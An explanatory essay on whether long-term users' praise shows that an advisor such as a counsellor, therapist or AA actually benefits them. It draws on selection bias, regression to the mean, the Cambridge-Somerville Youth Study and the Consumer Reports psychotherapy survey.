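# Can long-term users' testimony show that an advisor benefits them?

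## What a satisfied user's word can and cannot show

People who have consulted the same advisor for years often report that it has made their lives better. An advisor here means any person, programme or system that people consult about what to think or do, such as a counsellor, a financial adviser, a self-help group or an AI assistant. Testimony means what users say about the advisor's effect on them, whether in interviews, surveys, ratings or endorsements. It is easy to collect, and for many advisors it is the only evidence anyone has.

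The doubt dates back at least to the first century BC. In the third book of Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, a speaker tells two stories about Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet with a reputation for atheism. In the first, a friend on the island of Samothrace shows Diagoras pictures of people who survived terrible storms at sea, as proof that the gods answer prayers. Diagoras replies that he can see the people who were saved, but asks where the pictures are of those who drowned. In the second, Diagoras is on a ship in a storm, and the crew decide that they deserve it for letting him aboard. He points to other ships in the same trouble and asks whether they think he is on those too.

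The people in the paintings may all have told the truth about praying and surviving. But people who drowned could not commission paintings, so a visitor who looks only at survivors cannot learn whether praying helped. The other ships gave the crew a comparison group, because the crew could see what the storm did to ships with no atheist on board.

### Three things a user may mean

Someone who praises an advisor may mean "I like it", "I am better off than before", or "I am better off than I would have been without it". Only the third is a claim of benefit, because benefit is the difference between how a person's life goes with the advisor and how it would have gone without it. The life without the advisor is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it.

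Users have real authority on whether they like an advisor, though it has limits. Some psychologists treat this kind of authority as close to absolute. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes Michael Argyle's textbook, which says that people who say they are happy are happy. The same article cites Daniel Kahneman's objection that people may misremember the moments that made up a period of their lives. *Do we know how happy we are?* argues that people can also be badly wrong about their present feelings, because a mood can colour a whole day without their noticing it. Still, the client is probably better placed than anyone else to say whether she enjoys her sessions.

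To say they are better off than before, users must judge how they are now and remember how they were at the start, and people tend to revise such memories. To say they are better off than they would have been without the advisor, they must infer what would have happened. They have much the same evidence for this as an outsider would, and being the person concerned helps less than one might think. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence on such self-reports in 1977 and concluded that people mostly explain their own responses by applying a theory about what usually causes what, rather than by finding the cause through introspection. On this account, their explanations are right only when the true cause is both conspicuous and plausible.

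A long-term user's word is sometimes enough to show that something helps. A person who has worn glasses for thirty years knows they help because the room blurs every night when she takes them off. Thirty years of therapy don't give a patient the same repeated comparison between how she does with it and how she would do without it.

The economists Smith, Whalley and Wilcox tested harder cases in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), which covers three American employment programmes. Surveys had asked participants what the programme had done for them, and each programme had also gone through a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to receive something or not. The economists used the trial data to estimate how much each programme was likely to have helped different individuals or groups, then compared those estimates with the participants' own judgments. In two of the three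 trials they found essentially no relationship. In the third, of Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, which they suspect arose because the survey question was worded differently.

In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a paper on the job-training trial alone, the same economists report that participants' ratings did, however, correlate with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how much their situation had changed since before the programme. When asked about the programme's effect, participants seem to have compared their situation before and after it instead of estimating how they would have fared without it.

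Some studies have found better results. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) surveyed entrants in a business-plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 on average, and asked what would have happened if their luck had been reversed. Entrants in the control group had reasonably accurate expectations of the large effect of winning. Because they had never had the prize, this is evidence that people can picture a counterfactual, but not that satisfied users are reliable. Jakiela and co-authors, who studied enterprise programmes for young people in Africa, found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about the effects on what work they did. These cases meet Nisbett and Wilson's conditions, since a large grant is a conspicuous cause and whether someone runs a business is easy to see. Years of conversation meet them less often, because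 the effects, if any, appear slowly and are mixed up with everything else in a person's life.

### What makes a competent witness

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that only experience entitles a hearer to take a speaker's word. He held that people trust witnesses because, and to the extent that, they have found that reports of a given kind match the facts. He considered testimony suspect when, for example, the witnesses contradict each other, are few, or have an interest in what they affirm. Under C. A. J. Coady's definition, a speaker testifies only if she has the relevant competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly.

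Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere, meaning that she believes it, and competent, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. A hearer who stays alert for warning signs may presume competence on subjects that people nearly always get right. Fricker's examples include one's name, one's tastes, where one works and what one had for breakfast. The hearer may not presume competence on subjects that people often get wrong, and needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

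Fricker's presumption clearly covers "I like it", but the employment trials suggest that it shouldn't cover "I'm better off than I would have been." A before-and-after claim is harder to classify. Fricker extends the presumption to memories of very recent events, provided they aren't too finely specified, but a memory of how anxious someone was five years ago is both old and fairly specific.

Insincerity is the lesser worry because, as Fricker points out, speakers often reveal it in their manner, whereas honest error is much harder to detect. Some endorsements are paid for, and some reviews are fake. But a client who tearfully says that her counsellor saved her marriage almost certainly means it, and her tears are no evidence of whether the marriage would have recovered anyway.

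Not every philosopher accepts that hearers must keep watch in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a more generous default rule: it is correct to believe what one hears unless one has special reasons to object. The dispute makes little difference here, because evidence that people regularly misjudge a topic is clearly a special reason. According to the same article, hearers also have reason to doubt controversial or self-serving assertions.

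### How far praise should move a listener

The strength of a piece of testimony depends on a comparison: how likely users are to praise an advisor that benefits them, against how likely they are to praise one that does not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

P(praise | benefit) ÷ P(praise | no benefit)

The vertical bar means "given". A listener multiplies her initial odds that the advisor is beneficial by the ratio to get the odds she should hold after hearing the praise.

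Suppose that 90% of long-term users praise a helpful advisor and 80% praise a useless one. Praise is then only 1.125 times as likely if the advisor helps (0.9 ÷ 0.8), so hearing it from one user would move a listener who thought the chance of benefit was 50% to about 53%. Praise would be stronger evidence even if only 60% of users praised a helpful advisor, as long as just 10% praised a useless one. The ratio would then be 6, and the same listener would move from 50% to about 86%.

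With the original figures, a complaint is stronger evidence than a compliment. Ten per cent of users withhold praise from the helpful advisor and 20% from the useless one, so meeting one unimpressed long-term user halves the odds that the advisor is helpful and lowers the listener's probability from 50% to 33%.

This is close to how Hume reasoned about miracles. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he weighed whether it was more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event had happened. Miracle stories fail because the event is so improbable. The claim that a counsellor helps people is perfectly plausible, but testimony for it is weak because people might well praise a counsellor who didn't help them.

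A large number of testimonials would settle whether an advisor benefits its users if we knew how often similar users would praise a useless one. With a thousand users, a praise rate of 90% is easy to distinguish from one of 80%. But for most kinds of advice, nobody has studied a useless advisor with similar users, so we don't know whether 80% is the rate it would earn. Without that benchmark, praise from ten thousand users is little better evidence than praise from a hundred.

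### Why a useless advisor has satisfied users

A useless advisor can get a lot of praise from long-term users even if they are all honest and remember perfectly. Suppose a thousand people start using an advisor that has no effect, and 40% of them improve for unrelated reasons. The probability of still using it after a few years is 0.7 for those who improve and 0.2 for the others. That leaves 280 improvers (0.7 × 400) and 120 others (0.2 × 600), so 280 of the 400 long-term users, or 70%, truthfully report that they are better off than before.

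Now let the advisor do harm, so that only 30% of starters improve. The table adds a helpful advisor, under which 50% do.

| Advisor's effect | Improve, of 1,000 starters | Improvers who stay | Others who stay | Stayers who report improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| None | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Helpful | 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% |

Most of the harmful advisor's long-term users are better off than when they began, and say so. If a report of improvement counts as praise, the likelihood ratio between the helpful advisor and the useless one is 78 ÷ 70, or about 1.11, no better than in the earlier example.

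This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people who stay, reply or volunteer differ from those who do not. Tracing the people who left would remove it. Only 120 of the 600 who gave up the useless advisor had improved, and including all 600 gives the true improvement rate of 40%. That would answer Diagoras's question about the paintings, but to learn that the advisor caused none of the improvement, the investigator would also need to compare its users with similar people who never used it, the equivalent of his other ships.

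The example assumes that people who improve are more likely to stay. With some advisors, they are probably more likely to leave. People leave therapy because they have recovered, and those who remain after ten years may be the ones with the most persistent problems. If we swap the two staying probabilities, only 80 of the useless advisor's 500 long-term users, or 16%, would report improvement. Selection can therefore make an advisor look worse than it is, and a listener who does not know why people stay cannot tell whether their testimony overstates or understates the benefit.

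### Why so many people improve anyway

Regression to the mean can account for much of a figure like 40%, which may look generous for people who receive no real help. People who seek help at a low point tend to improve whether or not they are helped. *Implementation Science Workshop*, a commentary on a programme for very heavy users of health care, explains why. Any measured value combines a person's usual level with an element of chance. When the value is extreme, the chance element was probably extreme too, and is unlikely to be so again. Patients who use the most care in one year will therefore probably use less the next, with or without a programme.

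The size of the effect follows from how closely two measurements of the same people agree. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions and r is the correlation between them, then

expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ on a scale. If r is 0.5 for a mood scale, a person who signs up for counselling when she is two SDs below average can expect to be only one SD below at the later date, even with no counselling. She would notice an improvement that large.

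People rarely seek advice on an ordinary day, so almost any advisor gets some of this credit. People who run programmes can make this mistake as easily as those who attend them. *Regression toward the mean* gives the example of medical rehabilitation, where evaluators who overlook the effect typically attribute a patient's recovery to treatment, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that the mistake is easy to make whenever there is no equivalent comparison group. However, *Scientific Misunderstanding* stresses that saying someone's score changed "because of regression" does not explain the change. Something happened to the person, such as a divorce coming through, a new job settling down or an infection clearing. Regression describes the pattern that such events produce across many people, and a user who lived through them while also seeing a counsellor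 has to decide what to credit for the improvement.

### Self-justification and dependence

The imaginary users so far have been impartial, but real users have a stake in the answer. Self-justification is the tendency to judge or remember a past choice in a way that makes it look sensible, and someone who has given an advisor ten years and a good deal of money has a large choice to defend. Hume's interested witness usually stood to gain something from his audience, whereas a long-term user may only be protecting her opinion of her own judgement, and she can do so sincerely.

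Dependence is reliance strong enough that going without the advisor is distressing or leaves the person less able to act. It can make a user unable or unwilling to judge whether the advisor helps. A man who has not made an investment decision for fifteen years can guess how well he would do alone hardly better than a stranger could. If a counsellor is the only person a woman confides in, concluding that the sessions do nothing would mean facing their loss, so she has a strong reason not to examine whether they help.

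An advisor may still benefit users who depend on it, as insulin benefits diabetics. But if a user would praise the advisor whether or not it helped her, her praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a listener's belief about whether it helped. Dependence also keeps people from leaving, so such users are likely to be over-represented among those who have stayed longest.

### Benefit of what kind

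"Better off" can refer to feelings, such as less anxiety or more enjoyment. It can also mean that a person has achieved her own aims, such as leaving a job or finishing a degree. Or it can refer to things most people consider good regardless of how the person feels about them, such as health, money and skill. Someone can be better off in one of these senses and worse off in another. For example, a client may feel calmer for having a broker but retire with less money because of the fees.

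Users' testimony is most reliable about their feelings and least reliable about objective goods such as money, health and knowledge, where a bank statement, a blood test or an exam is usually more accurate than their impressions. Testimony about aims falls between the two. A user knows whether she finished her degree, but finishing it is weaker evidence that her life went well if the advisor helped choose that aim, or if she has come to want only what her narrowed options allow.

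All three kinds can be measured without relying on the user's opinion of the advisor. Even feelings can be tracked with a daily mood rating that never mentions the counsellor. The user still reports her own mood, but she isn't asked to judge the counsellor. Such measures show how a person is doing, but not whether the advisor made the difference. To judge that from a healthy bank balance, for example, we would also need to know something about what similar people earned without the advisor.

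## The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study: counselled boys who later said it had helped

Long-running programmes rarely track similar people who went without their help. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which sent counsellors to boys in two cities next to Boston between 1939 and 1945, is an exception. Decades later, many of the men said the programme had helped them. Researchers could check this by comparing the counselled boys' lives with those of an equal number of similar boys who had no counsellor.

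### Cabot's experiment

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who also taught social ethics, was appalled by a study of men from a Massachusetts reformatory, 80% of whom had reoffended. He thought it better to reach boys before they got into trouble, through what the programme called "directed friendship" with a paid counsellor. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), a history of the study by the team that now runs it, reports that most of the boys came to the programme through their schools, and the rest through welfare agencies, churches and the police. The boys were 5 to 13 years old. Cabot's staff took similar numbers of "average" and "difficult" boys, so that taking part would not mark anyone as a delinquent.

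Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, including health, temperament and home life, and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. When wartime shortages forced the study to shrink in 1942, its directors dropped whole pairs, which left 253 pairs, or 506 boys. McCord (1992), in *The Cambridge-Somerville Study*, explains that without the programme, the two boys in a pair could be expected to have similar lives. The control boy's life therefore serves as an estimate of how the counselled boy's life would have gone without the programme.

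Counsellors visited each family about twice a month, for five years on average. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that more than half the boys were tutored, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, a quarter went to summer camps, and most came into contact with the Scouts, the YMCA or similar organisations. Counsellors concentrated on family problems in about a third of cases. The control boys only supplied information about themselves, and the study barred its social workers from working with them.

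### What the men remembered

Joan McCord, a criminologist who had first worked on the study in the 1950s, set out in 1975 to find all 506 men. By 1979 she had traced 494. *When Helping Hurts*, a 2017 episode of Freakonomics Radio, describes one of the harder cases. A man's family insisted that he had died in a car crash in Canada. McCord's assistant Richard Parente eventually interviewed him in a bar in Cambridge and learned that his relatives had disowned him when he went to prison. A less persistent search would have missed him, and leaving out men who went to prison makes a programme look better.

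For her 1978 paper, McCord had replies from 113 counselled men and 122 controls, response rates of 54% and 60%. NZ Skeptics, a New Zealand sceptics' society, says about two thirds of the counselled men felt the project had helped, which would be roughly 75 of the 113.

Parente recalls some of the men volunteering that without their counsellors they "would've gone to prison" or would never have been "as good a person". McCord's son Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who helped with the tracing, remembers people calling the programme "one of the best things that happened in my life". Parente and Sayre-McCord were speaking about forty years after the interviews, so the wording may have become stronger with retelling, but McCord's abstract also reports that the men's evaluations were favourable.

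The remark about prison is a claim of benefit in the strict sense, but the men who made such remarks were a selected group. Some of the men had died, and nearly half of the others didn't reply. The directors had also decided in 1942 which boys to keep, based partly on how well each boy cooperated with his counsellor.

### What the records showed

According to Northeastern University, where the study is now based, the counselled men did no better than the controls on any outcome in this follow-up, and did worse on several. Among men with at least one conviction, the counselled men were more likely to have another. Counselled men were also more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure or heart trouble, to work in less prestigious occupations, and to die before 35.

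As a group, the counselled men were grateful for their counsellors, but they also described their work as unsatisfying more often than men who had never had a counsellor. Both findings come from the men's own reports, though the question about work did not ask them to credit or blame anyone.

In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, McCord (1981) found undesirable outcomes on a combined measure in 105 of the counselled men (42%) and 81 of the controls (32%). If the programme had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

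The table lists this alongside results from the other follow-ups. The figures on deaths come from *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), which is based on a search of death records 72 years after the programme ended.

| Follow-up | Measure | Counselled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (325 pairs) | Had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
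| 1948 (325 pairs) | Sent to an institution for older offenders | 8 | 15 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1956 (253 pairs) | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 1975–79 (253 pairs) | Had an undesirable outcome | 105 | 81 |
| 2016–18 (253 pairs) | Died before 40 | 18 | 14 |
| 2016–18 (235 pairs) | Had died by the end of 2017 | 220 | 210 |

Only the difference in undesirable outcomes is too large to attribute easily to chance. The 1948 figures on institutions are the only hint that the men who spoke of prison were right, but they involve only 23 boys, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

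### Why the men could not have seen it

By 1956, when the men were in their twenties, 146 of the 253 counselled men had no conviction for a serious crime, and neither did 158 of the controls, who had no counsellor. Any of those 146 could have remembered a rough neighbourhood and a kind adult who kept visiting, and naturally concluded that the adult had kept him out of prison. Nisbett and Wilson found that people tend to cite conspicuous, plausible causes, and a regular visitor is one. But a man's memories of his own childhood couldn't show him how the controls had fared.

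Harm would have been equally hard for the men to detect. If the 1979 figures are right and the programme rescued nobody, about 81 of the 105 counselled men with undesirable outcomes would have had one anyway, and the programme was responsible for the other 24 or so. No man could tell from his own experience whether he was one of the 24. For example, a man with heart trouble at 45 would not think to blame the person who taught him arithmetic when he was ten.

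Some of the men may still have been right that the programme helped them. An average effect of zero is compatible with a programme that helps some boys and harms others, and comparing groups can't refute one man's account of his own life. But the men can't have been right in large numbers. The counselled group ended up with at least as many men convicted of serious crimes as the control group, so if the counsellors had saved many men from a conviction, the programme would have had to push a similar number into one.

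Court files and death certificates also don't cover everything the men may have meant when they said the counselling had helped. The boys probably enjoyed the trips and the attention, and a few happier years around the age of eleven are worth something. Nobody measured whether they became better people in ways that leave no record.

### What might have done the damage

McCord had expected the follow-up to find benefits. When the results showed the opposite, she redid the analysis from the beginning and then looked for a cause.

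The best-supported explanation for the harm concerns the summer camps. Boys who spend unsupervised time together can reward one another's stories of stealing or drug-taking with laughter and attention, which criminologists call deviancy training. McCord found that the camps appeared to account for much of the harm. Brandon Welsh, the study's current director, told Freakonomics Radio that boys who went to camp more than once later offended more than those who went once. However, counsellors chose which boys to send, and they may have sent the ones they were most worried about. Comparing campers with their matched controls only partly solves this problem, because nobody selected the controls in the same way. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged this.

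Another possible explanation is that the boys came to depend on their counsellors and were harmed by losing them when the programme closed in 1945. Sayre-McCord says that the damage was more likely the longer a boy had been in the programme. This theory predicts that pattern, but so do most of the others, and counsellors may have kept up their efforts longest with the boys in most difficulty.

A third possibility is that the counsellors raised hopes that the boys' circumstances could not meet. Welsh and colleagues report that McCord's tests gave some support to a version of this. According to Sayre-McCord, the version McCord liked best was that fairly privileged counsellors passed on values and expectations suited to their own opportunities, but she died before she could test it. The men's dissatisfaction with their work fits the idea well, but this is weak evidence because the explanation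 was devised after the results were known and so was likely to fit them.

McCord also considered labelling, the possibility that a social worker's visits lead other people to see a boy as a delinquent, or lead him to see himself as one. Cabot had included both average and difficult boys to guard against this. The staff had assessed the control boys too, so only the visits and activities could have labelled one group more than the other.

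None of these explanations has been tested as well as the programme itself. The coin toss decided which boys got the whole package of visits, tutoring, camps and the eventual loss of their counsellor, so it can't separate the effects of each part. To do that, McCord had to compare groups of boys that had not been assigned at random. If dependence or raised hopes caused the harm, the closeness that the men remembered warmly would have contributed to it, and the most grateful men might include some of the worst affected.

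### Harm, or only no benefit?

The study is famous for having shown that a kindly programme did damage. The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation suggests.

The controls seem, by chance, to have started slightly better off. A coin toss decided the groups for nearly all of the 650 boys; the exceptions were eight who were matched after the programme began and 40 who followed a brother into his group. But Welsh and colleagues cite a count by the criminologist Denise Gottfredson, who found that the control group had the better average on 19 of 20 background variables, though the differences were small. Fathers, for example, were absent from 31% of the counselled boys' homes and 23% of the controls'. Such variables overlap, so this was less of a coincidence than it sounds, but the difference at the start could explain part of the counselled boys' slightly worse outcomes.

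The 1942 cut may also have biased the comparison. The directors dropped boys in pairs, which kept the groups equal in size, but they considered only the counselled boy's cooperativeness and the effort already invested in him. Keeping cooperative boys would tend to make the programme look better than it was, while keeping boys who had already taken up a lot of a counsellor's time could make it look worse.

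McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some differences by luck. Luck should favour each group about equally often, so the fact that the differences all went against the counselled men suggests that something besides luck was involved. This is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because drinking, crime, illness and early death tend to afflict the same people. The combined measure avoids counting one man's troubles several times, but McCord published it after she had seen the separate differences. The result on repeat offending is also weaker because it covers only men with at least one conviction. The coin toss balanced the full groups, but not necessarily the offenders within them.

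In 1978 McCord compared the two groups as wholes and kept men whose match was missing. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane criticised this in 2016, when they announced a reanalysis of the offending data. McCord's 1981 analysis did use pairs, and by then only five counselled men and seven controls were missing. Even if all seven of those controls had undesirable outcomes and none of the five counselled men did, the count would be 105 for the counselled men and 88 for the controls. That gap would still suggest harm, but chance could easily produce one of that size.

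Later work on mortality again weakened the case that the counselling did harm. Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths before 40, or before any of the five-year cut-offs up to 65, and the median age at death was 69 for the counselled men and 70 for the controls. They suggest that the earlier finding on deaths before 35 may have been a one-off. Yet they did not show that the two groups lived equally long, because the estimated risk of death at any given age was 18% higher for the counselled men, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher.

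So the safe conclusion is that the counselling did not help. Three follow-ups found no reduction in crime. A small benefit remains possible. On a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, the 1956 figures on serious crime are consistent with anything from a 4-percentage-point fall in the share of men convicted to a 13-point rise. Harm is more likely than benefit, but the evidence for it comes mainly from a single follow-up, and the 2022 history says new work on the men's offending into old age is still under way.

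Even on this cautious reading, the testimony is weak evidence, because about two thirds of the men who replied credited a programme that had no detectable benefit. If useless counselling generally earned praise from two thirds of recipients, and effective counselling earned it from all of them, praise would still be only 1.5 times as likely when the counselling worked as when it didn't.

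## Psychotherapy clients and members of Alcoholics Anonymous: praise that trials partly supported

The counselled men in the Cambridge-Somerville study praised a programme that did them no detectable good. Psychotherapy clients often speak just as warmly of their therapists, and members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), a fellowship in which people with drinking problems help one another stay sober, often speak just as warmly of AA. Randomised trials have shown that part of what they say is true, but have confirmed less than the most committed users believe.

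### What the magazine's readers said

In 1994 the American magazine Consumer Reports, which tests products and surveys its readers about goods and services, sent 180,000 readers a version of its annual questionnaire that also asked about mental health. It published the results in November 1995. The psychologist Seligman, who had advised the magazine on the survey, gave a fuller account in *The Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (1995). The mental health questions were for anyone who had sought help with stress or an emotional problem in the previous three years. About 22,000 readers returned the questionnaire, and some 7,000 of them answered these questions. About 3,000 of those had talked only to friends, relatives or clergy. The other 4,100 had gone to a professional, a family doctor or a support group, and 2,900 of them had seen a mental health professional.

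The magazine asked clients how much treatment had helped with the problem that brought them to it, how satisfied they were with the therapist, and how they had felt overall at the start and how they felt now. Its analysts turned the answers into three scores from 0 to 100 and added them up. Two of the scores record the client's opinion of the treatment, so the total is mostly testimony. The third, the change in how the client felt, comes from questions that don't mention the therapist, but it relies on the client's memory of how they felt at the start.

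Most clients reported large improvements. Of the 426 people who had felt "very poor" when they began seeing a mental health professional, 87% felt at least "so-so" by the time of the survey. In this group, 54% said treatment had made things a lot better, and another third said somewhat better. Average scores also rose with the length of treatment.

| Source of help | Average score (0–300) |
|---|---|
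| Any treatment, under one month | 201 |
| Any treatment, over two years | 241 |
| Mental health professional, up to six months | 211 |
| Mental health professional, over six months | 232 |
| Family doctor only, up to six months | 213 |
| Family doctor only, over six months | 212 |
| Alcoholics Anonymous | 251 |
| Other self-help groups | 215 |

Seligman had considered randomised trials the best way to test a therapy, but he wrote that this survey changed his mind. In a typical trial, therapists follow a manual for about 12 sessions with patients who have a single diagnosis. Outside trials, clients tend to have several problems and often choose their own therapist. The therapist changes approach when something isn't working, and treatment usually continues until the client is much better or gives up. If these features help people recover, trials will underestimate how much therapy helps.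 Seligman also thought a proper trial of long-term therapy was nearly impossible, because some patients would have to go untreated for years and others would need several years of a convincing but useless substitute.

He added that Consumer Reports accepts no advertising and had no stake in the answer. This is a good reason to trust the magazine, but the main doubts about the survey concern what honest clients can know.

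### Who replied, and what they remembered

Only about 13% of readers returned the questionnaire, which was normal for the magazine. People whose therapy had gone well may have been more likely to reply. To check, the magazine ran a second survey in which it paid the postage and compensated people for replying. The return rate rose to 38%, and the answers were no different. This is fairly reassuring about readers who replied only with these incentives, but 62% still did not reply. Nobody can say what share of therapy clients the survey reached, because it is unclear how many of the 180,000 had been in therapy.

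Clients also had to recall how they had felt before treatment, sometimes years earlier. Seligman accepted that their memories could be wrong, but suggested that the errors might be random and so would roughly cancel out in an average. He acknowledged that only further research could settle whether they were random. He also argued that the magazine's surveys of used cars and airlines depend on memory too, and that the magazine would have dropped those surveys if memory were so misleading.

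The comparison with cars is weak. An owner can report that the gearbox failed without working out what would have happened with a different car. The magazine can also check cars in a laboratory, for example by driving them into a wall at five miles an hour, but it had no equivalent test for therapists.

Howard, Krause and colleagues (2001), in *Syzygy, science, and psychotherapy*, examined the objections about who replied and what they remembered, and a third objection that the survey's outcome measures were of doubtful validity. They compared the survey with other evidence, including data on a large sample of psychotherapy patients whom researchers had followed prospectively, recording how they were doing during treatment instead of asking them to look back. This is a sensible way to test these objections, because if researchers assess clients at the first session, nobody has to remember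 how they felt, and people who later drop out are already in the sample.

Howard was not a neutral judge, since in 1986 he had reported a similar link between the amount of therapy and improvement, and Seligman thanked him for comments on the 1995 article. A more basic limit is that even a carefully followed sample of patients includes nobody who went without therapy.

### The missing comparison group

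Seligman called the lack of a control group a serious objection. About 3,000 of the magazine's respondents had talked only to friends, relatives or clergy and could have served as a rough comparison group, but the magazine did not ask them the detailed questions about how things had turned out.

Seligman looked within the survey for substitutes for a control group. Marriage counsellors' clients scored an average of 208 out of 300, against 220 to 226 for clients of psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, although the clients' problems were similar in kind and severity. Sympathy and the passage of time should have helped both groups about equally, so he inferred that the better-rated professionals helped in some further way. This is some evidence that professionals differ, but it doesn't show how any of them compare with no treatment. To estimate that, Seligman used people with less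 than a month of therapy as the closest thing to an untreated group. They scored 201, about 40 points less than people with two years or more of therapy, and by his reasoning the therapy accounted for the difference.

He also pointed out that clients credited their improvement to treatment rather than time. But this assumes that clients can tell the effects of the two apart, which the critics doubt.

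### Why the benefit of long therapy is the hardest claim to trust

The link between length of therapy and improvement is the finding that matters most for judging long-term users, and also the one most exposed to selection. Clients generally decided how long to continue as they went along, partly based on how they were doing, rather than being assigned a length. Improvement can therefore prolong therapy as well as result from it. The score also counts satisfaction with the therapist, which makes the problem worse because few dissatisfied clients stay with a therapist for two years.

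Seligman tested for this by looking at why people had stopped. If clients whom therapy wasn't helping tended to leave early, few early leavers should have said that their problem was resolved. But 60% of those who left within a month said so, as did 66% to 68% of those who left at any later stage. This is evidence against the simplest version of the selection explanation, though it relies on the leavers who replied and on their memory of why they left.

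But the same figures count against the claim that longer therapy works better. People who stopped after two years were hardly more likely to have resolved their problem than people who stopped after two months. Seligman could answer that the long-term clients started with worse problems, so an equal success rate was an achievement. We would also expect these figures if people stay until they feel well enough and some take longer than others.

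Another suspicion was that long-term clients were too loyal to their therapists to judge them fairly. Seligman found that people who had finished more than two years of therapy scored 242, and those still in it scored 245. So dependence on a current therapist probably does not explain the high scores. Self-justification still might, because people who have finished therapy may also want to believe it was worth what they paid.

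The best of Seligman's internal comparisons is with family doctors. If time alone made people better, the doctors' long-term patients should have scored higher than their short-term patients, but the scores were 213 and 212. Selection could also produce this contrast with therapy. People keep seeing a family doctor for things like blood pressure or a bad knee, whether or not the doctor helps with their mood. They have much less reason to keep seeing a therapist who doesn't help.

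*Are alcoholism treatments effective?* later re-examined Project MATCH, a large American trial of three talking therapies for drinking problems. Patients who attended more sessions did slightly better in the end, but the correlation was already there after one week, before they had received most of the treatment. This suggests that patients who were drinking less went on to attend more. Patients who dropped out without any treatment improved nearly two thirds as much in the long term as those who completed it.

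The article's conclusion that the treatments were not particularly effective is stronger than this evidence supports. Dropouts were not chosen at random, and some may have left because they had already recovered. The treatments also lasted only weeks, so the result provides little direct evidence about years of psychotherapy. But it shows that a link between attendance and improvement can arise largely before the sessions have had time to work.

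Seligman himself listed therapies that had done well in randomised trials, including cognitive therapy for panic disorder and, more modestly, for depression. Such trials support clients' claims that therapy helped them. But treatment in these trials usually ended after about 12 sessions, so they don't support a client's claim that a fifth year of therapy was worthwhile.

Seligman also objected that assigning people to a treatment at random could remove part of its benefit. Many people enter therapy demoralised, and he thought that choosing a treatment they believed in might itself help them recover. If he was right, researchers need a way to randomise without taking away people's choice, and those studying AA found one.

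### Alcoholics Anonymous and its grateful members

Some members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) praise it as warmly as users praise any advisor. The Irish Times' *Alcohol addiction* (2026) tells the story of Ali, a woman in her early sixties who drank heavily for 20 years. She first went to AA meetings drunk, and they did not help. She then had seizures, spent six weeks in a treatment centre, and drank again when she came out. She was living with her parents after her husband put her out of the house. During a second stay in treatment, staff told her never to pick up the first drink and to go to AA. At first she attended twice a day. She has followed the advice ever since and now sponsors new members, guiding them through the programme.

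Her recovery is real and impressive, but she can't tell how much of it she owes to AA. She stopped drinking after a frightening illness, two stays in treatment and nearly losing her family, and many people improve after such a low point. The timing of the interview also matters, because a researcher who spoke to her between the two stays would have counted her as one of AA's failures.

Alcoholics Anonymous World Services' *A Letter to the Media About Anonymity* (2026) refers to more than two million "successfully recovering members". This figure leaves out people who dropped out or didn't recover, just as the pictures Diagoras saw on Samothrace left out the sailors who drowned. Seligman gave a similar warning about AA's score of 251, the highest of any group he reported. AA encourages lifelong membership, so people who did well are more likely to have still been attending in the three years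 the survey covered. People it failed are often in no condition to fill in a long magazine questionnaire.

Studies that follow everyone who leaves treatment include people who did badly and might not have given testimony, but they don't show whether a program caused the recoveries. In a Norwegian study, *High effectiveness of self-help programs after drug addiction therapy*, 81% of people who regularly attended AA or its sister fellowship, Narcotics Anonymous, were abstinent, compared with 26% of the others. However, the study also raises the possibility that people who relapse tend to stop going, while those who are abstinent feel more comfortable at meetings.

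AA's results look very different depending on whether people choose it. *The Role of Mutual-Help Groups in Extending the Framework of Treatment* describes a long-term study in which drinkers chose their own form of help. After one year and after three, half of those who chose AA alone were abstinent, compared with about a quarter of those who chose formal treatment. Oxford University Press' *Web Box 10.4 Clinical Applications* reports nearly the opposite result from a study in which only one of three groups had a choice. After two years, about 37% of those treated as hospital inpatients were abstinent, compared with about 14% of those sent to AA and 15% of those who could choose.

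We would be wrong to take the second result as the true one. Forcing people into a voluntary fellowship is a poor test of it, for the reason Seligman gave, and a hospital stay is a demanding comparison. A fair test of AA required a trial in which people remained free to attend or not.

### Using random encouragement

Researchers cannot run an ordinary trial of AA, because they cannot make one group attend or keep the control group out of meetings that are free and open to anyone who wants to stop drinking. But they can choose at random whom to encourage to attend. Statisticians call this random choice an instrumental variable, because it changes how likely people are to attend but has no other connection with how much they drink.

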